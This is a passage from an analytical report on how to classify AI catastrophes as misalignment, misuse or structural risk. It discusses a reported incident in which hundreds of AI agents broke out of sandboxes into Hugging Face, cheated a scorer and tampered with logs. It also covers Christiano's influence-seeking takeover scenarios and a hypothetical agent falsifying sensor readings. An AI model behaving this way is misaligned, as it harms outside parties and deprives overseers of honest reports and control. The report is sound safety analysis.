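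Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt writes in a summary of the investigation (2026) that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer, the program that marks the test, into accepting such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

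METR thinks the AI systems broke into Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits OpenAI's description of the attack as a by-product. Both accounts depend on what OpenAI recorded and let outsiders see, although the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

### Seven hundred agents or one model?

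The obvious description is that 700 misaligned agents attacked a company. At least one agent refused to take part after deciding that another had uploaded malicious files, so refusing was possible. One agent that took part recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope.

But the counterfactual test gives a strange result if we apply it to one agent at a time. If a well-meaning agent had replaced any one of the 700, the other 699 would still have attacked. No single agent made much difference, so the cause would seem to be structural, as it was for the ten firms.

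This can't be right, because the 700 agents were all instances of OpenAI's models, not separate creations. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training a system over millions of instances. Copying can also spread a bad disposition to all of them. It therefore makes sense to replace the model, along with every copy of it. Equally capable models with the aims OpenAI intended would presumably not have attacked another company to fool a scorer. In the case of the ten firms, by contrast, replacing all the AIs with obedient ones changed nothing.

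The test was also badly designed. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express, and the sandboxes didn't keep the agents in. With solvable tasks and no way onto the internet, there would have been no break-in, whatever the models' dispositions, so the case counts as human error as well as misalignment.

It is harder to say whether there was also "one misaligned group" with an aim of its own. Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for goals or abilities that appear when systems combine but that none of them has alone. The agents at Hugging Face clearly gained ability by working together, because they could divide up a project that lasted days. There is less reason to think they gained a new aim, since Anthropic's models also broke into strangers' systems during tests, apparently without encouragement from other agents.

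Still, one of OpenAI's agents gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so the messages may have made some agents less reluctant. To help settle this, OpenAI could run the same models on the same tasks, with and without a message board, in a properly sealed copy of the internet. Suppose 20% of the agents attacked a simulated company when they were alone, and 58% did so when they could talk, which is roughly the share that joined the real attack. Communication would then account for the 38-percentage-point difference. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether different instances colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

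Like AISI's figures, the 58% isn't a failure rate for a lone agent, and some of the roughly 500 agents that didn't join may never have had a good opportunity to do so.

On the available evidence, this was not an attempted takeover either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whose essay the Indian Express discusses, point out that the agents were still trying to complete the tasks they had been given, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence so far that such agents have lasting goals of their own. They also say companies have been worse at basic controls than the two expected.

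In the same article, the lawyer Petra Molnar says AI companies engage in "responsibility laundering" by describing a system as autonomous or as a mere tool, whichever shifts the blame away from them. Responsibility can be spread so widely across the developer, the operator and the user that none of them seems to hold enough of it to be blamed. This is a problem in many multi-agent cases, but much less so here, because OpenAI trained the models, deployed them and gave them their tasks.

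### Christiano's two failures

Catastrophes that involve the whole economy are harder to classify, because nobody can replace one model and see what changes. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two of them. He considers both to be important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so he attributes them to people's inability to give AI systems the right aims.

Part I begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, reducing the number of crimes people report is easier than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier than helping him work out what he thinks. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that give quick, measurable feedback. Christiano expects that as machine learning improves, such goals will increasingly shape society, and human reasoning about the future will matter less.

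At first this goes well, and people do get richer. Eventually, companies make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Automated police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints, which is our grid agent's trick with the sensor readings on a national scale. Investors try to do good with their money, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily.

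These examples don't all have the same cause. The adviser that deceives an investor is working against the person it is supposed to help, so it is misaligned by almost any definition. A company's AI that manipulates customers may be doing what its shareholders want. If every AI faithfully served its owner, the investor would not be deceived, but the customers might still be manipulated.

Part II is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers train AI by trying out many behaviours and keeping those that score well. Christiano argues that a system that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get it. Testing whether a system *seems* nice may not help, because seeming nice would also be the best strategy for a system seeking influence. He doesn't know how often such systems would appear. He finds it reassuring that training changes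 a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to pretend.

If many of these systems end up running important institutions, they behave well until people have become too dependent on them to recover from many failures at once. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack occurs. A few systems fail, which makes the crisis worse, and the influence-seekers have less and less reason to keep cooperating. They don't need to communicate to coordinate, because the same events change all their incentives at about the same time.

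This looks a bit like the reserve run, where a price swing made every agent withdraw at once. But after the reserve run, engineers can restart the grid and change the rules. Christiano emphasises that after Part II, powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably can't get rid of them. That is misaligned takeover, even if the AIs never form a single government. Part I is a less certain case because, although people lose their influence for good, they often lose it to systems pursuing a crude version of something people asked for.

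Christiano doesn't think there is a clean line between the two. An automated company that cheats its customers and one that runs off with the money could differ only in how badly the original goal has broken down.

### Critch's production web

Critch puts more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines software that helps managers make profitable decisions and gradually replaces the managers. Companies that automate faster make better deals, so the others must automate too or fail. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web, which can eventually produce everything it needs without people.

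For a while, the web supplies people with very cheap goods. Regulators can't keep up, and nobody can show in court that cheap goods are harming consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The web then uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of which it needs.

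Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and countries with strict regulations lose business to countries with looser ones. Humanity dies out in every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and he catches up.

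Critch offers two explanations of the catastrophe, which he considers compatible. The first is that many agents each played a significant part, though none was the main cause. The second is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. The first explanation suggests giving every AI a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch thinks we arguably need both remedies, and he doubts that aligning or shutting down particular systems would be enough.

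Critch's story may be mostly about misalignment, with competition playing a smaller part. A company truly aligned with its shareholders presumably wouldn't use up the oxygen they breathe, and Critch's companies aren't clearly aligned, since their real objectives are opaque products of training.

The example of the ten firms partly answers this. A company that pollutes may gain its own shareholders 3 while everybody loses 1, and if enough companies pollute, all the shareholders end up worse off. But shareholders can also vote, and very capable AIs could help them design rules and catch companies that break them. The main disagreement is about whether people could still make and enforce such rules once the economy moved much faster than they did. Critch's version with competing countries is one reason to doubt that they could. But a reviewer of the post notes that Critch assumes much of the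 economy always makes the most efficient change, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist.

### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the production web as part of a taxonomy based on accountability. They begin by asking whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the AI. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, its expectations and intentions determine the type:

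- Type 2 is harm from AI that its creators didn't expect to have a major effect on society.
- Type 3 is harm from AI that they expected to have a major effect, but a good one.
- In Type 4, they expected harm as a side effect and went ahead anyway.
- In Types 5 and 6, they intended harm. Type 5 is for criminals and Type 6 for states.

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so in principle every catastrophe fits exactly one type. That makes probabilities easier to add up under this scheme than under most others in this report. The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real example of Type 1 on a smaller scale. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

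The case of the ten firms would be Type 1 if many different developers had built the firms' AIs. A much larger version of the Hugging Face attack couldn't be Type 1, however many agents took part, because one company made them all. It would probably be Type 2, which includes leaks from a laboratory.

The drawback is that no type corresponds to misalignment. If one company's AI took over the world, the case would be Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company had expected. If influence-seeking systems from fifty companies took over, as in Christiano's Part II, it would be Type 1, which also includes catastrophes in which every AI was obedient. A forecaster can't work out the probability of misaligned takeover from these types without separating out the takeover cases within each one. Critch and Russell do have a good reason for organising the scheme this way, since many systems built for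 different purposes may have no single "creator's intent" to compare them with.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go furthest in shifting the fault away from individual AIs. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and consumers get most of their money by working. For more than a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow his orders.

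If AI does these jobs more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily neglect their citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the police. People might still get richer for a long time. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

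Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everybody an income would just move the problem, because citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. Limits on AI have a similar weakness, because a country that adopted them might fall behind the countries where people had lost the most influence.

Gradual loss of control differs from an AI-enabled coup, in which a leader uses AI to replace the people whose cooperation he needs. AI still replaces those people, but nobody plots it, and there may be no human winner. Chin also describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event causing it. He expects much of the response to involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

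Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can happen even while each AI system achieves its own local goals. If they are right, the scenario is structural under the counterfactual test and isn't misaligned takeover in the strict sense. They also use "misaligned" to describe an economy, a culture or a state that no longer gives people what they want, so it would be a mistake to count their scenarios as cases of disobedient AI just because the paper uses the word "misalignment".

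I'm not sure every AI in this story could be so well aligned. An adviser that cared about its user would presumably warn him that he was giving away his influence. The paper suggests developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. But a warning is only useful if people can act on it together, because any worker, company or country that held back alone would still lose out.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A financial crash, a war or a successful political backlash could interrupt it. A sudden takeover could also do so, before the slow catastrophe had time to finish.

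The table compares the scenarios by asking what would happen if every AI had different aims but the same abilities.

| Scenario | If every AI did what its owner wanted | If every AI cared about everyone affected | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms | Same harm | No harm | Structural; misalignment only in a broad count |
| Hugging Face | No break-in | No break-in | Misalignment and human error |
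| Christiano's Part I | Less harm, but companies might still exploit customers | Little harm | Misalignment, with competition as a further cause |
| Christiano's Part II | No takeover | No takeover | Misaligned takeover |
| Production web | Disputed | Probably no extinction | Structural, or misalignment if the companies' objectives are not their owners' |
| Gradual disempowerment | Same loss of influence, according to Kulveit and colleagues | People might still lose influence, but to AIs that looked after them | Structural; misalignment only in a broad count |

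### Is "structural" a category at all?

Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) with Jess Whittlestone, takes seriously Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original idea of structure as a way of looking at risks. To prevent avalanches, for example, one can watch every hiker or look at how steep the trails are. Looking at steepness may work better if many different hikers could set off an avalanche. On this view, asking what proportion of AI risk is structural is as odd as asking what proportion of avalanches are "steepness avalanches".

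Clarke and Whittlestone think some risks arise mostly from incentives. One of their examples is Part I of Christiano's story, which they say could happen without malice or incompetence. Christiano presents the same story as a failure of intent alignment. Both descriptions can be right. Much of the harm would not have happened if the AIs had shared their owners' aims, and the owners might have waited until they knew how to build such AIs if they hadn't been racing each other.

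In a later comment, Clarke was less keen on the categories. He wrote that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often "a complicated mixture of all three". One could call a risk structural if it is mostly due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. Another commenter suggested using a scale from law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, known risks and negligence to true accidents. If the ten managers had seen the figures, they knew each cut would hurt the other nine firms, so the harm would count as a known side effect, close to intended harm on that scale.

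Critch makes a similar point using the example of a war between two countries that each threaten to destroy the other if attacked. One country's warning system malfunctions, and everybody dies. The malfunction was an accident, but it was fatal only because both countries relied on threats. He concludes that the labels "accident" and "harmful process" can both apply to the same event.

The wider literature is also divided. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published work, records each risk's presumed cause and whether the harm is intentional. Publications consistently describe misuse as something humans do on purpose. For multi-agent risks, no combination of cause and intention covers more than 32% of the entries. This could mean that researchers disagree, or just that multi-agent risks are more varied. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defends the idea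 of structural risk and divides it into earlier social causes, earlier causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. But he calls these categories interrelated, so they wouldn't give a forecaster separate groups to count.

Clarke is right that most disasters have mixed causes, but a category can still apply if it depends on what would have prevented the disaster rather than on how much each cause contributed. Suppose the grid collapses if at least six of our ten firms cut their reserves, and all ten do. At two firms, the manager wants a blackout. At three others, the AI cuts reserves to improve a score, even though the owners have forbidden it. The remaining five firms cut their reserves because it is profitable.

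Replacing only the two malicious managers removes at most two cuts, and replacing only the three disobedient AIs leaves seven, so the grid collapses in either case. Replacing both groups would prevent the collapse. A fine of more than 2 also prevents it, because it stops the five firms that were acting for profit and leaves five cuts. It seems fair to call this collapse structural, even though half the firms had a malicious manager or a disobedient AI.

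Now suppose the grid is sturdier and collapses only if eight firms cut. The fine would still prevent the collapse, but so would replacing the three disobedient AIs. The counterfactual test, as we have used it so far, would class this as misalignment. It classes a catastrophe as structural only if replacing the AI would not have prevented it and neither would replacing the human, so it doesn't check whether better rules would also have worked. Estimating how much of the risk is structural therefore requires imagining different rules as well, and many catastrophes will probably have more than one sufficient remedy.

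## When human and AI are both at fault

Some catastrophes happen only because a person and an AI system both did something wrong, so fixing either fault would have prevented them. Grace built her essay on misalignment and misuse around such a case. Bob owns a company and is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. Many other companies are buying similar AIs, which are gradually accumulating resources and influence, and whose goal is only for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that these AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business leaders who expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future still buy petrol vehicles for their companies.

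Eventually the AIs put all the resources in the universe into thriving twenty-first-century businesses. Grace considers this future worthless and asks whether it came from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

### Does Bob's story need both faults?

Grace answers that it took both Bob and the AI. The AI's strange aims make the bargain terrible for the rest of the world, but Bob still has to accept it, and he does because he cares about his business and hardly at all about the distant future. Grace adds that the makers of the technology, or the legislators, may have made a mistake in leaving such a decision to Bob. She thinks an economy could quite naturally destroy the future in this way.

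Bob isn't trying to harm anyone, so "misuse" is a slightly awkward word for what he does. He is more like the utility managers who postponed repairs even though they knew the grid might collapse.

One reply to Grace is that an intent-aligned AI would have handed control back to Bob. Suppose every company buys a strategy AI, and the AIs come to manage nearly everything, but each does what its owner wants. The resources then still belong to Bob and the other owners in a meaningful sense. The owners might divide them very unequally, but they presumably wouldn't spend whole galaxies on keeping up the appearance of a business. If that is right, solving misalignment would have saved the future, and so would persuading people like Bob not to buy the AIs. Both categories are then worth keeping, because solving either problem would have been enough.

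Solving intent alignment would also make Bob more eager to buy, since the AI would be trying to help his business. If the owners don't care about the distant future, an AI that serves them faithfully may waste it too. That would differ from Grace's story, in which the waste comes from the AIs' own goals.

Replacing Bob with a more public-spirited owner would not change the outcome, although replacing all the buyers would. If Bob refuses to buy the AIs, his competitors will still buy them, so his business fails and the AIs end up controlling the future anyway. He might happily sign a contract forbidding these AIs if everybody else signed it too. His story is probably best described as misalignment combined with bad incentives.

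The grid provides a simpler case, which this report calls the neglected grid. Suppose the utility's managers knowingly postpone repairs, and the agent falsifies its sensor readings to protect its score. Timely repairs would have prevented the equipment failure, and honest readings would have let crews reach the failing equipment before the damage spread, so the blackout required both faults.

### Giving a mixed case one label

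In the discussion of Krueger's essay, Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone builds an AI to make himself dictator but fails to align it, and the AI takes over for itself, Bensinger counts this as an accident, in the older sense that includes misalignment. He argues that the builder's goal doesn't matter if the builder was completely unable to achieve it, because events and their result will look basically the same as in other accidents.

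This is sensible if the AI would have escaped anyone's control. A charity that built the same AI to cure diseases would have caused the same catastrophe, and the same alignment research would have prevented it. But if the would-be dictator gave the AI control of an army, which the charity would never have done, then his ambition was part of the cause, even though he never got to rule. Whether Bensinger's rule gives the same answer as the counterfactual test depends on how much the AI needed his help.

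Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that people had sought an outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. The distinction makes little difference in the case of a would-be dictator who never imagined losing control, but it matters a great deal in the case of Bob, who foresaw the harm without seeking it. Elsewhere in the discussion, Krueger wrote that a known side effect isn't an accident.

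Bensinger's reason also applies only to people who fail completely, so it doesn't cover Bob, who gets the thriving business he wanted. Someone might also succeed only for a while, as when a dictator rules for ten years before his AIs overthrow him. It seems better to count that as two catastrophes, a human seizure of power followed by a misaligned takeover.

Another rule is to classify a catastrophe by its last cause. In Bob's story, the AIs act last, so the catastrophe would count as misalignment. But an AI agent also acts last when it carries out a saboteur's orders, so this rule would classify most misuse of agents as misalignment.

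Following the first cause avoids this, but it is hard to say which cause is first. Bob bought the AI before it accumulated its influence. The developer had trained it before that, and legislators may have decided even earlier to leave such products alone. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) uses the order of causes more carefully, dividing the total risk of a disease among several causes according to their sequence. This is reasonable when there is a natural sequence, as when a poor diet raises blood pressure and high blood pressure then leads to a stroke. But human recklessness has no fixed place in the sequence, because people can be reckless before, during and after an AI's training.

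A forecaster can also give the neglected grid two labels. This is accurate but counts the case twice, like the overlapping blackouts earlier. A separate category for "both" is probably the best way to publish a forecast, since readers can reassign the mixed cases using their own definitions. Anyone who needs a single number still has to decide how to split them.

### Why two causes can add up to 200%

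Epidemiologists have met the same problem with diseases that have several causes. They use the attributable fraction, which is the proportion of the risk that would vanish if one cause were absent:

attributable fraction = (*P* − *P* without the cause) / *P*

Here *P* is the probability of the disease, or in our case the blackout. In the neglected grid, replacing the agent with an honest one prevents the blackout, and so does replacing the managers with careful ones. The agent's misalignment and the managers' recklessness therefore each have an attributable fraction of 100%, which adds up to 200%.

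Shares of responsibility can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A house light needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The light fails without any one of them, so each is 100% responsible for the light and the system contains "500% causality". The total has no upper limit, because one can always list more things that the light needs.

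It is therefore a mistake to subtract one cause's attributable fraction from 100% and attribute the rest to other causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have used fractions of about 25% for the major risk factors for breast cancer to imply that known causes do not account for the other 75%. That may be true, but many of the cases in the 25% could also have required other causes. Similarly, if better alignment would remove 60% of the risk from AI, better human behaviour might remove 10% of it, or 90%.

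The fractions can also be too small. In the earlier case where a saboteur and an agent's falsified readings would each have brought down the grid alone, each has an attributable fraction of 0%.

### Splitting the total with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among several contributors so that their shares add up to it. To calculate the shares, we start with none of the causes, add them one at a time, and record how much each one increases the probability of the catastrophe. We repeat this for every possible order, and each cause's share is its average increase.

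In the neglected grid case, the two causes can be added in only two orders. If the managers' recklessness comes first, it adds nothing, because repair crews still respond to accurate readings. Adding the misaligned agent then raises the probability from 0 to 100%. In the other order, the agent adds nothing and the managers' recklessness adds 100 percentage points. Each cause's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, which is 50%.

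Real causes usually change probabilities less dramatically. Suppose the chance of a blackout this winter is 20% with both faults, 10% with only the misaligned agent, 5% with only the reckless managers, and 1% with neither. When we add the agent first, it contributes 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points. When we add it second, it contributes 20 − 5 = 15. Its average is

(9 + 15) / 2 = 12

out of 20, or 60% of the risk. The managers contribute 4 points or 10, for an average of 7, which is 35%. The remaining 5% is the one percentage point of risk that the grid would have had anyway. The attributable fractions are higher, at 75% for the agent and 50% for the managers.

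Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, do this averaging for diseases, but they remove the causes in different orders instead of adding them. They show that the contributions have the same total in every order. In our example, removing the agent first prevents 75% of the risk, and removing the managers next prevents another 20%. Removing the managers first prevents 50%, and removing the agent next prevents another 45%, so the total is 95% either way. Ferguson and colleagues apply the method to ten risk factors for strokes, which have 3,628,800 possible orders, and recommend sampling at least 1,000 orders at random rather than using them all.

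They also warn that causes affect each other. A better diet may prevent some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, and a calculation that ignores the second route can be wrong. Similarly, people will change their behaviour when AI alignment improves. A utility that knows its agent is honest might postpone even more repairs, and Bob would be more likely to buy. The counterfactual test holds such reactions fixed, which is right for explaining a particular disaster, but a forecast of how much risk alignment research would remove should include them.

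Splitting the total also has a drawback: it doesn't show whether both faults need fixing. The Shapley value is 50% for each fault whether a blackout needs both faults or either would have been enough. In the first case, fixing one fault prevents the blackout, so fixing both would be wasteful if one were cheap to fix, but in the second case fixing only one is useless.

| Question | Figure that answers it | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
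|---|---|---|---|
| What would better alignment prevent, if people behaved as before? | Attributable fraction of misalignment | 100% | 0% |
| What would better human behaviour prevent, if the AI stayed the same? | Attributable fraction of human error | 100% | 0% |
| What would both improvements prevent together? | Joint attributable fraction | 100% | 100% |
| How can we divide the total so that the shares add up? | Shapley value | 50% each | 50% each |

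The ten electricity firms show how much these figures can differ. Two had malicious managers, three had disobedient AIs and five were seeking profit, and it took six cuts to bring down the grid. The profit motive therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, while malice and misalignment have 0% each. The Shapley values are about 67% for the profit motive and 17% each for malice and misalignment, because the three groups can be added in six orders, and the profit-seekers bring the total to the six cuts needed in four of them, while each of the other groups does so in one.

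The split also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose the blackout also required a regulator to skip an inspection and a developer to skip a test. If we count the four necessary faults separately, each gets 25%, so misalignment's share falls from 50% to 25%. If we group the three human errors together, misalignment's share returns to 50%, even though the blackout is the same. Forecasters who use the Shapley value should choose their list of causes before calculating, and should publish it.

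*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes another way to make the shares add up. Its "causal pie weights" divide a disease among groups of causes, each of which is enough to produce it, and the weights always total 100%. Under this approach, the neglected grid would have a single pie containing both faults, which resembles giving mixed cases their own category.

*Unraveling Causality* distinguishes asking "what if?" from asking "why does it happen?". An attributable fraction answers a "what if?" question, while a list of the faults that were together enough to cause the grid's collapse explains why it happened. The Shapley value is more like an accounting rule for dividing up the damage, and it doesn't measure blame either. A court could reasonably hold the managers responsible for most of the damage even though the calculation assigns them only half.

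### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a 2024 talk he intended partly as a provocation, Richard Ngo suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, so there would be no need to split these cases. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and that from then on it will look much like an AI that decided to do the same thing on its own.

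Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Either the humans or the AIs may be in charge, and possibly nobody knows which. Ngo thinks people working on technical safety or governance usually don't need to know who is in charge.

On the technical side, Ngo argues that misalignment and misuse have very similar solutions. Researchers worried about misalignment want to detect an AI that behaves well for a while and then switches to a completely different policy. Those worried about misuse want to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that make the model's behaviour change radically. Misaligned AIs might also pass each other secret messages. Ngo compares these to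 jailbreaks because both are inputs that lead an AI to do something bad, although jailbreaks usually come from humans.

Ngo argues that, for governance, who the actors are matters more than whether humans or AIs are leading them. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people often discuss bioweapons as a problem of terrorists using freely available AI. The terrorist threat seems a good reason to restrict such models. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anybody publishes it, so if they are the main danger, publishing more models might help by strengthening everyone else's defences. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major military.

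Ngo would therefore distinguish coalitions partly by their size. People who fear small groups tend to worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large groups worry about it becoming too concentrated. He hopes that a shared way of thinking will stop AI safety from splitting into two camps over this.

Nielsen (2025) takes a similar view of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental danger, whether or not ASI goes rogue, is that it will confer raw power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue ASI implausible. Talking about coalitions might persuade some of them, since a coalition could be dangerous even with humans firmly in charge.

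Ngo is convincing about detection and defence. Guards outside a parliament don't need to know whether a human secretly controls the approaching robots, as in an AI-enabled coup. But the term "misaligned coalition" leaves out whether a better-aligned AI would have prevented the harm. Suppose ten officers and a thousand military AIs seize a capital. In one version, the officers planned the coup and the AIs obeyed them. In another, the AIs planned it and tricked the officers into believing they were defending the government. Both groups are misaligned coalitions, and the same security measures might stop either. But replacing the AIs with equally capable ones that faithfully serve the officers would prevent only the second coup.

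A government deciding how much to spend on alignment research and on checks against disloyal officers would want to know how likely each version is. So would a forecaster estimating the share of risk due to misaligned takeover. Both could use Ngo's category for the total, but would still need to divide that total according to what each replacement would have changed.

The term also covers only part of AI risk. In the neglected grid example, nobody was trying to gain power. Bob bought a legal product, and the AIs in his story might acquire everything through ordinary contracts. Whether they belong to a misaligned coalition depends on what "illegitimate" means, and that could be as hard to settle as whose intentions count for alignment.

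### A record to fill in for any case

If two forecasters disagree about a mixed case, it helps for each of them to write down:

- which outcome they are trying to explain
- who wanted that outcome
- who foresaw it, and whether they expected it or only knew there was a risk
- what would have happened with an equally capable AI that had the intended aims, and whose intentions those were
- what would have happened with competent and well-meaning people, with both replacements, and with different rules
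- which label follows under each test, and how they count cases with more than one cause.

The outcome needs to be specific, because better alignment can prevent an AI takeover but not a catastrophe. If the AI had been perfectly obedient, the would-be dictator would have ruled the world himself. Here is the record for three of the cases, assuming that the would-be dictator is also the developer and that Bob's developer didn't intend the AIs' strange aims.

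| | Neglected grid | Would-be dictator | Bob's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Long blackout | AI rules the world | AIs control the distant future |
| Who wanted it | Nobody | The AI | The AIs |
| Who foresaw it | The managers knew the risk, and the agent may have known more | The AI, and perhaps the dictator | Bob suspected it |
| With a better-aligned AI | No blackout | The dictator rules instead | Owners probably keep control |
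| With better people | No blackout | No takeover, if the AI needed his help | No change if only Bob is different, but a better future if all the buyers are |
| With both | No blackout | Neither he nor the AI takes over | People keep control |
| With different rules | No blackout, if regulators enforce repairs | Depends on whether anyone could enforce them | A better future, if everyone must refuse such AIs |
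| Label by who wanted it | Accident | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Label by developer's intent | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Label by fault in the objectives | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Label by counterfactual test | Human error and misalignment | Misalignment, and misuse if the AI needed his help | Misalignment, with a structural cause |

Most of the tests classify all three cases as misalignment, which is more agreement than one might expect for cases this mixed. Only the counterfactual test reveals the human contribution, and it also shows what a forecaster would need to find out about the dictator before giving his case a final label.

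*The AI risk repository*, from a team at MIT, uses a much shorter record. The March 2026 version codes each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Each risk gets exactly one code of each type, which allows 27 combinations. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks it had collected from 74 documents. It attributed 42% to AI systems and about 38% to humans, and coded the other 21% or so as "other". Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each.

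These percentages describe the risks people have written about. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a forecaster can't use the 42% as the probability that an AI, rather than a human, will cause a catastrophe.

The repository calls a risk intentional if it occurs as an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. This answers the question Krueger put to Bensinger and makes Bob's story intentional to the extent that he expected the AIs to take control. The entity is harder to choose. The team uses "other" for risks that arise from humans and AI interacting, and also for risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. The neglected grid would therefore get the same code as risks whose causes nobody has explained, even though we know exactly what each party did wrong.

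The longer record distinguishes such cases by including what each replacement would have changed. It takes more work to complete than the repository's three answers, which a researcher can often find in the text of a paper. The MIT team says it hasn't yet formally tested whether independent users can reliably classify new risks with its categories. It would be worth testing whether people agree on either kind of record by giving two groups the same twenty scenarios and seeing how often their labels match. With the longer record, one could also see which answers account for the differences.

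## Calculating the share of risk due to misaligned takeover

Once a forecaster has decided which scenarios count as misaligned takeover, she can calculate its share of AI risk as a weighted sum. She supposes that an AI catastrophe has happened and divides 100% of probability among the ways it could have come about. These percentages are conditional shares. She then gives each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as misaligned takeover, and adds up the products:

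share = *p*₁ × *w*₁ + *p*₂ × *w*₂ + *p*₃ × *w*₃ + …

Here *p*₁ is the conditional share of the first scenario and *w*₁ is its weight. She multiplies the result by the total probability of an AI catastrophe to get the probability of misaligned takeover.

A weight of 1 means that every catastrophe in the scenario counts, and a weight of 0 means that none does. Weights in between are ambiguous. If she gives "economic collapse caused by AI" a weight of 0.4, she may mean that AI ends up in control after 40% of such collapses. Or she may mean that every such collapse has mixed causes and that she attributes 40% of each to misalignment, perhaps using the Shapley value. The sum is the same either way, but it measures how often AI ends up in control only if the weights are proportions of cases.

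Two forecasters may agree on the probabilities, and so expect the same events, but still publish very different figures for misaligned takeover because they disagree about the weights.

### A survey of 75 researchers

The most useful public data for this calculation come from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The researchers then gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios":

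- In *Superintelligence*, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little that people value. The name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- In Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking AIs take over, and humans die out or permanently lose all their influence.
- In Part I of the same essay, AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals, and people permanently lose some of their influence. Cases that also involve *Superintelligence* or Part II do not count here.
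- In *War*, developments in AI worsen a war between humans until it becomes an existential catastrophe. The immediate cause is what people deliberately do, but it would not have happened without AI.
- In *Misuse*, one or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI, with the same result. Misuse in a war of the kind just described does not count.

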